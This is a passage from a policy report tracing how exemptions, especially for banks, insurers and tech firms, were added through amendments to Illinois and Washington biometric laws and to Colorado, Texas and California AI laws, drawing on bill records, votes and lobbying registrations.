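| Oregon | July 1, 2024 | Federally insured banks and credit unions, among others |
| Minnesota | July 31, 2025 | Certain institutions that the state regulates or licenses |
| Montana | October 1, 2025 | Chartered banks and credit unions, insurers |
| Connecticut | July 1, 2026 | Banks and credit unions that meet the conditions, certain insurers, regulated securities firms |
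| Delaware | January 1, 2027 | Banks, credit unions, savings associations, insurers, regulated securities firms |

In Montana, Connecticut and Delaware, banks kept an entity-level exemption while smaller or newer kinds of lender lost theirs. The wish to avoid regulating the same company twice explains part of this, since examiners visit banks regularly and most car dealers have no similar oversight. It doesn't explain why a bank's website visitors should have fewer rights than a car dealer's, when GLBA protects neither group. Banks may also have been better organised than payday lenders and car dealers, as Olson's theory would predict.

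Other states are still adopting the broad version. Louisiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and Vermont passed general privacy laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23, and at least one of the new laws exempts GLBA institutions outright. According to LexBlog, that law also exempts nonprofits, universities, public utilities and registered polling organisations. In New Jersey, by contrast, the ban on selling sensitive data has applied since June 30, 2026 to any person or company, however few people's data they hold.

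The federal law these clauses refer to may also change. A House committee advanced a rewrite of GLBA in 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *GLBA Modernization Legislation* (2026). Connecticut exempts data under GLBA "as amended from time to time", so if Congress extended GLBA to more data, Connecticut's exemption would expand without a vote by the state legislature.

### Copying, scope and motive

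The bank exemptions in Illinois and Washington share a run of 32 identical words, and Illinois passed its version nine years earlier. Two drafters are very unlikely to have written the same passage independently. Washington may have copied Illinois, or both states may have used a third text, such as a trade association's model clause.

Washington's next exemption, for health data, refers to "Title V" of a federal "health insurance privacy and portability act". HIPAA's real name contains "accountability" and not "privacy", and its privacy provisions are in Title II. GLBA's privacy rules are in Title V, so the drafter probably reused the bank sentence and forgot to change the number. The same chapter names HIPAA correctly in its definitions, which suggests that different people wrote the two parts or that nobody compared them.

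States can also copy a bill that failed. The Future of Privacy Forum says Louisiana's 2026 law follows the framework of the Washington Privacy Act, which Washington's legislature never passed. Texas's security exemption for AI lists security incidents, identity theft, fraud, harassment and "malicious or deceptive activities" in the same order as Virginia's privacy law, so the list may have come from a template rather than a local lobbyist.

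An exemption's wording can also have effects that its drafters may not have intended. Illinois legislators have considered excluding information that a company converts to "a mathematical representation" from the definition of a biometric identifier. Face recognition normally works by turning a face into a list of numbers and comparing the list with others. Depending on the final wording, the exclusion could remove most face recognition from BIPA without mentioning it.

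The motive for an exemption is harder to tell from its text. Another Illinois bill, *An Act concerning civil law*, would exempt "vehicle safety technology", which it defines as a system that takes images from inside or outside a vehicle and predicts safety-related events, including driver fatigue and distraction. Companies already sell products that fit this description to trucking fleets, so it is reasonable to suspect that a seller asked for the exemption. But a legislator worried about tired drivers could have written the same definition, and the bill does limit how long companies can keep the data and bans them from using it to identify anyone.

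The origins of the bank exemptions are also hard to trace. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, "specifically called for an exemption for credit unions" in its lobbying on California's law, arguing that they already complied with GLBA. California didn't exempt them as institutions, but Virginia later did. The lobbying is good evidence that the industry wanted the exemption, but not that it obtained it in Virginia, where an Amazon lobbyist had given the bill's sponsor a draft. Legislative records can also be split between bills. In April 2025 Connecticut's proposal to narrow its bank exemption was in SB 1356, but it became law two months later as part of SB 1295. Someone who looked only at the history of SB 1295 could miss the earlier hearings and conclude that there had been none.

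## Amendment records: the Illinois and Washington biometric laws

Illinois and Washington exempt banks in almost word-for-word the same language. The exemption entered the Illinois bill on May 28, 2008, two days before the House passed it. Illinois publishes each version of a bill, a dated list of actions and votes, and transcripts of floor debates, so anyone can find the exact date when most of BIPA's exemptions were added. The same records cover two later, failed attempts to loosen the law for photographs. Washington's records cover a bill that took three sessions to pass and shrank during that time.

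### Illinois SB 2400, version by version

State Senator Terry Link introduced SB 2400 on February 14, 2008. Its opening findings cited Pay By Touch, a company that was testing fingerprint payments in Illinois. As introduced, the bill covered public agencies as well as private companies (Illinois General Assembly, *SB2400*, 2008). It exempted criminal investigations, but a state licensing office that took fingerprints without consent would have owed each person $1,000 or $5,000, the same as a supermarket. Banks, hospitals and contractors had no exemption. The definition of a biometric identifier already excluded photographs, signatures and writing samples, so the photograph exclusion, which later became one of the most contested parts of the law, was not added by amendment.

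On March 12 Link amended his bill in committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* (2008) repeated the exclusion of photographs and also excluded laboratory samples, donated organs and stored blood. It added "facial recognition" to the examples of a biometric identifier. Covering facial recognition while excluding photographs makes most sense if the drafters saw a photograph and a face scan made from it as different things. The enacted law refers to a "scan of hand or face geometry" instead of "facial recognition".

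The dates and votes in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008).

| 2008 | Version | Who had to comply | New exemptions | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | As introduced | Public agencies and private companies | Photographs, signatures, writing samples; criminal investigations | None |
| March 12 | Senate committee amendment | The same | Laboratory samples, donated organs; offices that issue driver's licences | Committee, 8–0 |
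| April 16 | Senate floor amendment | The same, with agencies starting in 2011 | Prisons, probation, occupational licensing, background checks on public employees | Senate, 58–0 |
| May 28 | House Amendment 1 | Private companies only | GLBA institutions and their affiliates; patient data | Committee, 12–0 |
| May 30 | House Amendment 2 | Private companies only | Government contractors | House, 113–0 |
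| July 10 | Senate accepts the House's changes | Private companies only | None | Senate, 42–0 |

The Senate spent two months adding exceptions for particular government uses. The House Executive Committee then removed every duty on public agencies. In their place, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* (2008) of May 28 set up a 27-member committee to study how government used biometrics and report before January 1, 2009. The committee's members were to be appointed by the end of August, but the governor did not sign the law until October 3.

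The bank exemption came in the same amendment. In February, the bill's findings had listed "banks, grocery stores, gas stations, and school cafeterias" as places where companies were testing fingerprint payments. The House version has the same list without the banks, though that deletion may date from the Senate's rewrite in April. As a result, the enacted findings omit the fact that the exempt industry was one of the test sites.

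Representative Kathleen Ryg, the House sponsor, brought the bill to the floor on May 30 with the second amendment. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), she presented the amendment as a "technical correction" that also removed a clause on local ordinances, and did not mention contractors at that point. After members adopted it by voice vote, she said the whole bill provided "exemptions as necessary" for hospitals, organ donation, licensed fingerprint vendors, government contractors and "banks that are covered under Federal Law". She said the bill was urgent because Pay By Touch had gone bankrupt and a California court had approved the sale of its database, so thousands of shoppers didn't know what would happen to their fingerprints. She ended by saying she knew of "no opposition to the legislation".

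Nobody asked a question, and the House passed the bill 113 to 0. The unanimous vote doesn't show that members had noticed the bank clause, because the bills just before and after this one passed by the same margin, in a session whose transcript runs to more than 260 pages.

The record does not show who asked for that clause. The amendment's listed author is the Executive Committee, and no one mentioned a bank or trade association in the floor debate. Ryg's phrase about federal law suggests that she wanted to avoid two sets of rules, but GLBA does not require a bank to get consent before it takes a fingerprint, and the clause also covers a bank's affiliates. A bankers' association may have asked for the clause, or committee staff may have thought of it or copied it from somewhere. Ryg's remark about opposition came two days after the clause went in, so banks may have objected to the earlier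 text, or may never have noticed it.

All of these versions kept the right to sue, with its $1,000 and $5,000 awards. Companies later fought hard over that clause, but there is no sign in the 2008 debate that any of them foresaw how much it could cost.

### The 2016 photograph amendment

By the spring of 2016 plaintiffs were suing companies under BIPA over software that found faces in users' photos and suggested names for them. Shutterfly, which sells photo books, settled one such case in April. On May 5 a federal court in California let a class action against Facebook go ahead, according to Illinois Policy's *Amendment to exclude Facebook facial-recognition technology from Illinois' privacy law*. Google faced a similar suit.

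Three weeks later, on May 26, Link filed an amendment to the law he had sponsored in 2008. He attached it to HB 6074, a bill on unclaimed property that had already passed the House 114 to 0. The session was due to end in five days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) would have made four changes:

- The exclusion for "photographs" would become one for "physical or digital photographs".
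- Data derived from a photograph would never count. BIPA already excluded derived data from "biometric information", but not from "biometric identifiers", so plaintiffs could argue that a face scan made from a photo was an identifier. The amendment applied the exclusion to both terms.
- A "scan" would mean data collected in person, by passing a detector or an electronic beam over part of the body. Software that runs on a photo someone uploaded from home would not fit.
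- A new finding would call the changes "declarative of existing law", meaning that BIPA had never covered these things.

The last change mattered most to the companies already in court, because a judge who accepted it could have applied the new definitions to scans they had already made. Illinois PIRG (2016), a consumer group, objected that the amendment would remove people's protections retroactively. As the original sponsor, Link had some standing to say what the law had meant, but his own amendment of March 2008 weakens his account because it listed facial recognition as a biometric identifier next to the exclusion for photographs. A defender of his account could reply that the House dropped the words "facial recognition" before the bill passed.

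On May 27 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent Link a letter with ten co-signatories. EFF (2016) pointed out that nearly all face and iris recognition starts from a digital photograph, so the amendment would have left BIPA protecting little more than fingerprints and voiceprints.

The evidence is enough to say that Facebook wanted the amendment and worked for it, but not that it wrote the text. According to *Tech Giants Allegedly Behind 11th Hour Push to Gut Face Recognition Law* (Roberts, 2016), Facebook publicly thanked Link for trying to "clarify the scope of the law he authored" but would not confirm or deny that it had helped with the drafting. Google didn't comment. Chris Dore, a lawyer for the people suing Facebook, blamed both companies but admitted that his evidence was circumstantial. It included Facebook's hiring of a Chicago law firm known for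 lobbying. Two years later, Bloomberg reported as fact that Facebook had lobbied for the change.

The amendment stalled within days, though accounts of how differ a little. In its letter, EFF thanked Link for deciding that same Friday not to move it. *Push to Weaken Face Recognition Law Falls Short, For Now* (Roberts, 2016) reports that Dore said it faltered at a committee hearing that Sunday, while Link's office would say only that it was "on hold" for further study. A law firm's note, Proskauer's *Proposed Amendment to Illinois Law Could Change Shape of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2016), mentions heavy lobbying by opponents and the approaching end of the session. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 6074* (2016), lists no committee vote on the amendment. In November the Senate tabled it and filled HB 6074 with land transfers in two counties, so the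 resulting law gives readers no reason to connect it with face recognition.

### SB 3053 and Google's lobbyists

The next attempt began with a nursing home in State Senator Bill Cunningham's district. He told Miller (2018), in *Biometrics bill faces tough hurdles* on the political news site Capitol Fax, that the home had replaced its time cards with a fingerprint reader without knowing that it had to notify its staff. Each worker scanned a finger four times a day, so at $1,000 a scan, damages for 200 workers would come to $800,000 a day.

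Cunningham's bill of February 2018 exempted companies that used biometric data only for employment, fraud prevention or security. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 3053* (2018), it also exempted companies that didn't sell the data, or that protected it to the same standard as their other sensitive records. Any one of the three conditions was apparently enough, so the exemption reached far beyond nursing homes.

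Then Google's lobbyists and the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which had Facebook as a member, worked with Cunningham on a new version, according to Bloomberg's *Google Aims at Privacy Law After Facebook Lobbying Failed*. He filed two amendments on April 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3053* (2018) tightened the original exemption, because a company now had to meet all of its conditions, including a documented process for deleting the data. It also added several new ones:

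- "Data generated from" photographs, video or audio recordings would not be a biometric identifier. Unlike the 2016 text, this put voiceprints made from recordings outside the law too.
- A fingerprint or face scan would count only if the company linked it to something like a driver's licence or social security number.
- A company that deleted the data within 24 hours would not need consent.
- Cloud providers that acted for their users would be exempt, and so would companies that supplied software for collecting biometrics on a personal device.
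- The act would not apply "in any manner" to a company that complied with a list of other laws, including the state's data breach law. Almost any company with ordinary data security could have tried to use this.

The nursing home needed only the employment exemption. An exclusion for data from photographs didn't help with its fingerprint clock, but it matched Google's argument in court that BIPA didn't cover photos. Facebook was due to go to trial in July in a case on behalf of more than six million users, with damages of up to $5,000 per violation. At one violation per user, the total could have reached about $30 billion. Bloomberg counted more than 140 BIPA lawsuits since 2014, most of them brought by employees. Employers could have avoided many of these cheaply, since a clause from 2008 lets a company make signing the release a condition of employment.

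The 2018 record is better evidence of industry influence than anything from 2008. It includes named organisations, a date and a clause that fits a defence in a pending case, and Cunningham confirmed that he would keep meeting Google's lobbyist, the Chamber and privacy groups. Google declined to comment on its role, and Facebook said it had no part in the drafting or lobbying. Cunningham also gave a public reason: he wanted people in Illinois to have technology that was available everywhere else, and Google had kept its app for matching selfies with museum portraits out of the state. The 2018 text contained no statement that it was declarative of existing law, so it might have helped the companies less in pending cases.

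The timing was bad for the bill because Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress that week about the misuse of Facebook users' data. Miller wrote that the uproar had frayed nerves in the statehouse. EFF (2018) wrote to Cunningham that businesses could collect and make money from people's biometric data without their knowledge. Trial lawyers, especially the few firms that brought BIPA cases, were "hotly opposed", and Miller thought they had a lot of influence in the legislature. On April 10 the Senate's Committee on Assignments, which decides whether an amendment gets a hearing, held both amendments back. The committee handling the bill postponed its hearing twice that month. Cunningham blamed "misconceptions" about the bill, which died when the legislature's term ended in January 2019. The records don't show whether the scandal or the lawyers did more to stop it.

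### Washington's HB 1493

In January 2015 Representative Jeff Morris proposed Washington's first biometric bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1094* (2015). The short bill would have barred anyone from capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose without telling the person and getting their consent. The House passed an amended version 91 to 6. A Senate committee amended it again and split over the result, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1094* (2015), and the bill stalled.

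In 2016 Morris tried again with a version that restricted *enrolling* an identifier instead of capturing it (Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2ESHB 1094* (2016)). Under this version, a shop could probably have scanned faces if it didn't store them. The House passed it 87 to 10, but the Senate again did not. Criticism also came from outside industry. In a letter, EFF (2016) agreed with Morris about the dangers of biometrics but opposed the bill "in its current form".

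Morris and four co-sponsors introduced HB 1493 in January 2017. Under the first draft of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1493* (2017), anyone who enrolled a biometric identifier to identify a person had to give clear notice and get consent, whether or not the purpose was commercial. By March 2, when the House passed the bill 81 to 17, a company could instead give notice, get consent or provide a way to prevent later use. The rule now applied only to a "commercial purpose", defined narrowly in terms of marketing unrelated products. The enacted law's statement of intent is broader than its rules because it dates from the first draft.

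Some of the narrowing may have suited the sponsor. Morris told GeekWire that he wanted to keep people's characteristics out of "the junk-mail culture", and a law about marketing does roughly that. But a year earlier he had described a broader aim to GeekWire (2016), to stop the secret collection of people's most personal information.

Trade groups opposed the bill even in this form. Morris was the only witness in favour at the Senate hearing, and the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017) lists three against: CompTIA and TechNet, which represent technology companies, and AWB, the Association of Washington Business. Opponents testified that the bill might increase litigation, although only the attorney general could enforce it, and that its definition of an identifier was ambiguous. They also asked to limit the law to identifiers collected in person. Link had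 tried to add the same limit to BIPA ten months earlier, so the idea was probably circulating in the industry, although this doesn't show who started it. Some technology companies were neutral, according to the same testimony, and none supported the bill.

The Senate passed the bill on April 11 by 37 to 12. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017) records a single vote in each chamber, so the Senate apparently accepted the House's text unchanged. If so, the trade groups gained nothing further by testifying in the Senate, and the House made the important concessions between January 20 and March 2. Votes against the bill in the House rose from 6 to 10 to 17 over the three years. This rise is hard to interpret, because some members may have found the bill too weak and others too strict. Representative Tana Senn, who voted no in 2017, said that some of the technical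 definitions needed more work.

### Exemptions before and after the first lawsuits

Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 amendment came to a vote. After a law passes, anyone who wants an exemption needs the legislature to act, and a committee can stop the change by doing nothing. The banks had a much easier time in 2008. Their exemption was one paragraph in a bill that everybody wanted to pass before the session ended, and a legislator who disliked the exemption would have had to hold up protection for thousands of Pay By Touch customers.

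Lawsuits also create opponents. In 2008 no one earned a living from BIPA claims, and the people the bank clause would affect had no reason to know about it. By 2018 some law firms depended on the statute, and privacy groups could send out a detailed objection within a day of an amendment. This fits the prediction about organised opponents from Olson's and Stigler's work.

The later attempts are also much easier to trace. A defendant has to state its argument in court, so anyone can compare it with the wording of an amendment, as with Google's argument about photographs. There was no such filing for the banks. Histories of lobbying on biometric laws are therefore likely to include a lot about the technology companies, which failed, and little about whoever won the bank exemption, which is still in force.

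The wording differs too. The 2008 clause names a type of institution by citing GLBA, while the 2016 amendment and the 2018 photograph language changed definitions. Companies had a practical reason to prefer changing definitions, since their liability depended on what words such as "scan" and "photograph" meant.

Washington complicates the comparison. Its exemptions came before the law passed, yet trade groups attended the hearing and the bill took three sessions, probably because companies had seen the Illinois lawsuits by 2017. Whether an industry already knows what a law could cost it may matter more than whether the law has passed. Companies apparently didn't know in 2008, when Illinois created a private right of action without a recorded fight. Washington's law has no private right of action. Two states are too few to settle this, and they differ in many other ways.

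In 2024, after the lawsuits began, Illinois passed an amendment to BIPA, sponsored by Cunningham, that gave every defendant some relief on damages instead of exempting an industry. Some business groups opposed it because it was not retroactive and did not protect data centres, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Hundreds of bills pass, including changes to state's biometric data privacy law*. Bills to exempt security scans and some fingerprint time clocks have made little progress. The House sent the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838* back to its Rules Committee on March 27, 2026, and a matching Senate bill went to the Committee on Assignments that February.

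## Amendment records: state AI laws on automated decisions and chatbots

In April 2024 Colorado legislators took up a bill on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It passed 28 days later, with exemptions for insurers, banks, health providers and small employers that were not in the first draft. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect, so no company ever relied on those exemptions. Their history is still useful because Colorado publishes each version of a bill and each lobbyist's position on it, with dates.

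Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, in eight areas including hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Companies that built or used such a system had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those that used one also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system every year, tell people about it and let them appeal against an unfavourable decision. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

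### Colorado's exemptions in 2024

The most visible exemption in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was a list of technologies. The version Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced on April 10 named 14, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls and web hosting. The enacted version named 18, adding cybersecurity, AI-enabled video games, anti-fraud tools that don't use facial recognition, and chatbots that give information or recommendations under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

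The list probably exempted nothing that the law would otherwise have covered. In the enacted text, a listed technology lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was not high-risk anyway. For example, the law would have applied to a landlord who used AI in a spreadsheet to rank tenants. Even without the list, it would not have applied to a spreadsheet that added up the rent. The list may have served mainly to reassure software companies.

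Other exemptions mattered more:

| Who or what | April 10, as introduced | May 3, passed by the Senate | May 8, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | No exemption | Exempt if they run an AI programme under state insurance rules at least as strict as the act | Exempt if they are under the state's law on insurers' algorithms; so are developers of the AI they use |
| Banks and credit unions | No exemption | Exempt if examined under AI rules at least as strict as the act | Same |
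| Health providers under HIPAA | No exemption | Exempt for AI recommendations that a provider must act on and that are not high-risk | Same |
| Users of AI with under 50 staff | No exemption | No risk programme or yearly assessment, on conditions | No public website statement either |
| Systems with federal approval | Exempt if approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Exempt if approved by any federal agency, or if they meet federal standards | The standards must be at least as strict as the act; approval by some mortgage bodies also counts |
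| Open-source general-purpose models | Exempt from documentation duties | Duties gone, so no exemption needed | Same |
| Security and fraud prevention | Exempt | Exempt, except facial recognition | Same |

The Senate replaced the bill's entire text twice before passing it. Senator Dylan Roberts moved the first replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), on April 24, and the committee adopted it without objection, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2024). Rodriguez offered the second, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), on May 2. The text that the Colorado General Assembly printed after the Senate vote included the insurer, bank, health and small-employer clauses.

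The clauses differ in how much they exempted. The health clause covered only recommendations "not considered to be high risk", and nearly all of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, so hospitals gained little from it. Small employers still had to take reasonable care and explain decisions to the people affected, and they lost the exemption if they trained the system on their own data. To be exempt, a bank had to show that its regulator's rules on high-risk AI were equivalent to the act's and required the bank to audit its systems and correct discrimination. It isn't clear that any regulator had such rules in 2024.

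Insurers faced a similar test until May 4, when a House committee removed it. In the Colorado General Assembly's text after that committee, an insurer complied with the whole act by being "subject to" an existing state law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms, along with any rules under it. The same applied to developers who sold AI to insurers. The state's insurance commissioner had so far written detailed rules only for life insurance, so a car insurer could have been exempt from the act because of an insurance law that as yet required little of it. On the same day, the committee added an equivalence test to the clause on federal standards.

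### What Colorado's lobbyists reported

Colorado's 72-hour reporting rule makes the dates in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill tracker's copy of the registrations, a useful guide to when lobbying positions changed. State Farm, Cigna and the associations of life insurers and of property insurers all registered in April as wanting to amend the bill. State Farm's lobbyist switched to "monitoring" on May 5, the day after the House committee dropped the equivalence test. Cigna's lobbyist did the same on May 6, and the two associations' lobbyists did so on May 7. The Colorado Bankers Association, whose clause kept its test, stayed at "amending" until the bill passed.

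This appears to fit the vote-winning explanation, in which an industry gets a late exemption and stops resisting. However, Tesla and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, also moved from amending to monitoring on May 6, and neither had a stake in the insurance clause. The AFL-CIO had testified against the bill two days earlier. The session ended on May 8, so some lobbyists may simply have finished their work.

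A second match concerns mortgages. On May 7 or 8 the House extended the federal-approval clause to systems approved by companies overseen by the Federal Housing Finance Agency. These include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and supply software that checks whether a loan qualifies. The Colorado Mortgage Lenders Association had registered as "amending" on May 6. The timing makes the association a plausible source of the extension, but its registration does not include the wording it wanted.

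Few people supported the whole bill. The tracker lists only Consumer Reports as "supporting". BSA (2024), the software industry's trade group, wrote to the committee chair on the day of the Senate hearing. In its *SB24-205 Opposition Testimony* (2024), the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, on behalf of more than 1,000 businesses, asked senators to reject the bill. The AFL-CIO also opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024) summary of the House hearing. Unions and business groups presumably disliked the bill for opposite reasons.

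According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, and the Senate accepted the House's changes that day. Governor Jared Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed it on May 17 "with reservations". He warned of a complex set of duties and a patchwork of state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). In April, his office had told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the state needed to be thoughtful about regulating a complex technology.

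### The exemptions proposed in 2025 and the 2026 replacement

A state task force spent most of a year on the complaints. BSA supplied a marked-up copy of the whole act in December 2024, which the legislature's website still hosts. It's the kind of record that was missing for the bank exemption in Illinois, because it sets out an industry's preferred wording before the next bill. That bill, SB 318, followed in April 2025. BCLP's *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act* (2025) describes several new exemptions:

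- **Recruitment tools.** Employers that used high-risk AI solely to find and hire outside candidates would have been exempt, subject to conditions on staff numbers and disclosure. BCLP thought this might be the most important change, because so many companies use such tools.
- **Open-weight developers.** The definition of "developer" would have excluded people who offered systems with open model weights. A company that published a hiring model for anyone to download would have had no developer duties, and each employer that used it would have had to work out its risks alone.
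- **Developers with disclaimers.** A developer could also have left the definition by not promoting its system for consequential decisions and by stating in its contracts that the system was not designed for them.
- **Small developers.** Some disclosure duties would not have applied to a developer with less than $10 million from investors, less than $5 million in annual revenue and under five years in business. Its customers could use the system for only 10,000 consequential decisions a year in 2027, falling to 2,500 in 2029.

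The small-developer threshold is better designed than most because it is based on the number of people affected as well as revenue. The law would still have covered a startup whose product screened a million tenants, however little the startup earned.

Business groups welcomed the exemptions for small companies and open-source developers as more workable, while digital rights groups objected that the bill would weaken consumer protections, according to Amy Miller's *Amended Colorado AI Act introduced to mixed reviews* (MLex, 2025). The bill failed. The legislature instead moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

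By the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law in federal court, and President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer. Polis had meanwhile convened a working group, whose proposal became SB 26-189. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about cost, some of which had suggested that technology firms would avoid the state. Rodriguez, who led the original law, also sponsored its replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

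Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, calling it "a big step in the right direction", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) emphasised that the law repealed significant portions of the 2024 act and delayed the start again. The new law replaces the "high-risk" category with "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a decision. It relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

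Colorado reduced its AI law's burden on everyone it covered, much as Illinois did in 2024 when it limited damages under BIPA. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending, insurance and health care among the areas the new law still covers.

### Keeping a human in the loop

SB 318 would also have limited many duties to systems that were the "principal basis" for a decision, that is, systems that made decisions without meaningful human involvement. Companies have asked for versions of this exclusion in many states. Technology companies and their lobbyists argue that exempting systems with a "human in the loop" would encourage compliance and innovation, according to Amy Miller (2025), *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation*. Consumer advocates reply that the exemption would help companies escape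 regulation.

Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the 50 best applications and picks someone. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the score was a substantial factor because it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so the employer had to explain the result to the 950 people whose applications nobody read. Under SB 318, the employer could have argued that the recruiter's choice of a cut-off was meaningful involvement.

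There is a reasonable case for the exclusion when a manager weighs the evidence and only glances at a score, because ordinary discrimination law already applies to the manager and heavy duties might discourage a useful second opinion. But the company controls whether a human takes part. It can add an employee who approves 300 recommendations an hour, and people who work at that speed tend to accept what the software suggests. A narrower exclusion could require the reviewer to have the time, information and authority to overrule the system.

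Lobbyists sometimes proposed much wider wording. Miller reports that they sought exemptions for systems that involve humans in their "training, evaluation and operation". People help train and test almost all AI systems, so an exemption that required human involvement in only one of these stages would cover nearly all such systems.

Colorado's 2024 bill became stricter about which AI systems it covered as it was amended. The first draft counted an AI output as a substantial factor only if it was "a key factor" in a human's decision. It also excluded systems that improved work a human had already completed or that did a preparatory task, in wording very close to the EU's AI Act. The final text dropped both exclusions and counted any output that assisted a decision and could change it. The 2026 law's phrase, "materially influence", seems to set a standard between the two. Human sign-off probably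 doesn't automatically exempt a system, but a company can still argue that the software's influence was slight. New York City's law on hiring tools depends on a similar judgement about the software's influence.

### Texas HB 149

Texas began with an approach similar to Colorado's. A draft that circulated before the 2025 session, filed as HB 1709, would have required companies that built or used high-risk systems to meet duties of care and complete impact assessments. Its replacement, HB 149, mostly bans particular purposes. No one may develop or deploy AI to incite self-harm or crime, to discriminate unlawfully or to produce unlawful sexual images. Its bans on social scoring and on using biometric data from online images to identify people apply only to government bodies. Illinois did the opposite in 2008, when legislators exempted public agencies, but not companies, from BIPA.

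The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, considered the bill's new text much more specific than the "far vaguer" first draft and was pleased that it contained no private right of action. It reported that the most significant change in the Senate Business and Commerce Committee was an exemption for insurers and federally insured financial institutions. The stated reason was that they already had to obey many laws on discrimination and unfair practices.

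TCJL replied that energy companies, utilities and manufacturers were also heavily regulated, yet the committee had not exempted them. If overlap with other laws justified the exemption, it should have covered every company that those laws already barred from discriminating, which is nearly every employer. Insurers and banks may have been exempted because they asked more effectively, although TCJL does not identify who requested the clause.

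The exemptions for insurers and banks are narrower than TCJL's complaint suggests. TCJL described these businesses as the only ones outside the bill's new duties, but its own outline lists both exemptions in the section on discrimination. An insurer whose chatbot incited self-harm would apparently still be liable. A separate clause prevents the law from giving any agency except the Texas Department of Insurance power over the business of insurance. Banks qualify for their exemption if they comply with all federal and state banking laws. Unlike Colorado, Texas doesn't require those laws to be as strict as the one they replace.

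HB 149 also created the two AI exemptions in the Texas biometric law, for training and for security. The list of security purposes matches the one in Colorado's 2024 act almost word for word, but only Colorado excluded facial recognition. Two other clauses restrict companies. A photograph's presence on the internet no longer counts as consent to collect biometric data from it, unless the person pictured made it public. This is a problem for companies that build face databases from social media. If a company trains AI on biometric data and later uses the same data for another commercial purpose, the old duties and penalties apply.

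The Texas attorney general sued Meta and Google, two of the largest AI developers, under the biometric law in 2022. The state settled with Meta in July 2024 and with Google in May 2025, while HB 149 was in the Senate. Despite the timing, no known record links the cases to the training exemption. TCJL's clause-by-clause account of the biometric changes mentions neither company. The exemption would also have given Meta little defence, because the state's complaint was about software that recognised people in users' photos, and the exemption leaves out identification. In Illinois, by contrast, the 2018 amendment matched an argument that Google was making in court. A more likely motive in Texas is that companies training image, voice and video models wanted to avoid similar lawsuits.

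The governor signed HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### California SB 243

California's SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, took effect the same day. It regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

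The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It then excludes three groups of products:

- Bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity, research or technical help. The word "only" matters here, because a general assistant that some people treat as a friend doesn't qualify.
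- Characters in video games, if they can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response.

The customer-service exclusion is probably the oldest. Earlier versions of the bill seem to have had a short form of it, which the State Assembly widened to cover other business uses. The game and speaker exclusions appear to date from amendments in early September 2025, days before the final vote. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support after the late changes. Senator Josh Becker, a co-author, defended the weaker text, saying it dealt with the harms without asking companies to do things they could not do.

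The motive for the exclusions is uncertain, but they are carefully drafted. The game and speaker clauses depend on how a product behaves, not who sells it, so the law still covers a game company that lets a character talk freely about a player's depression. The speaker clause adds less than it seems to, since a device that can't sustain a relationship wouldn't meet the main definition anyway. It may also exclude fewer devices over time, even without an amendment, as makers give voice assistants a memory of past conversations.

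## Amendment records: the European Union's AI Act

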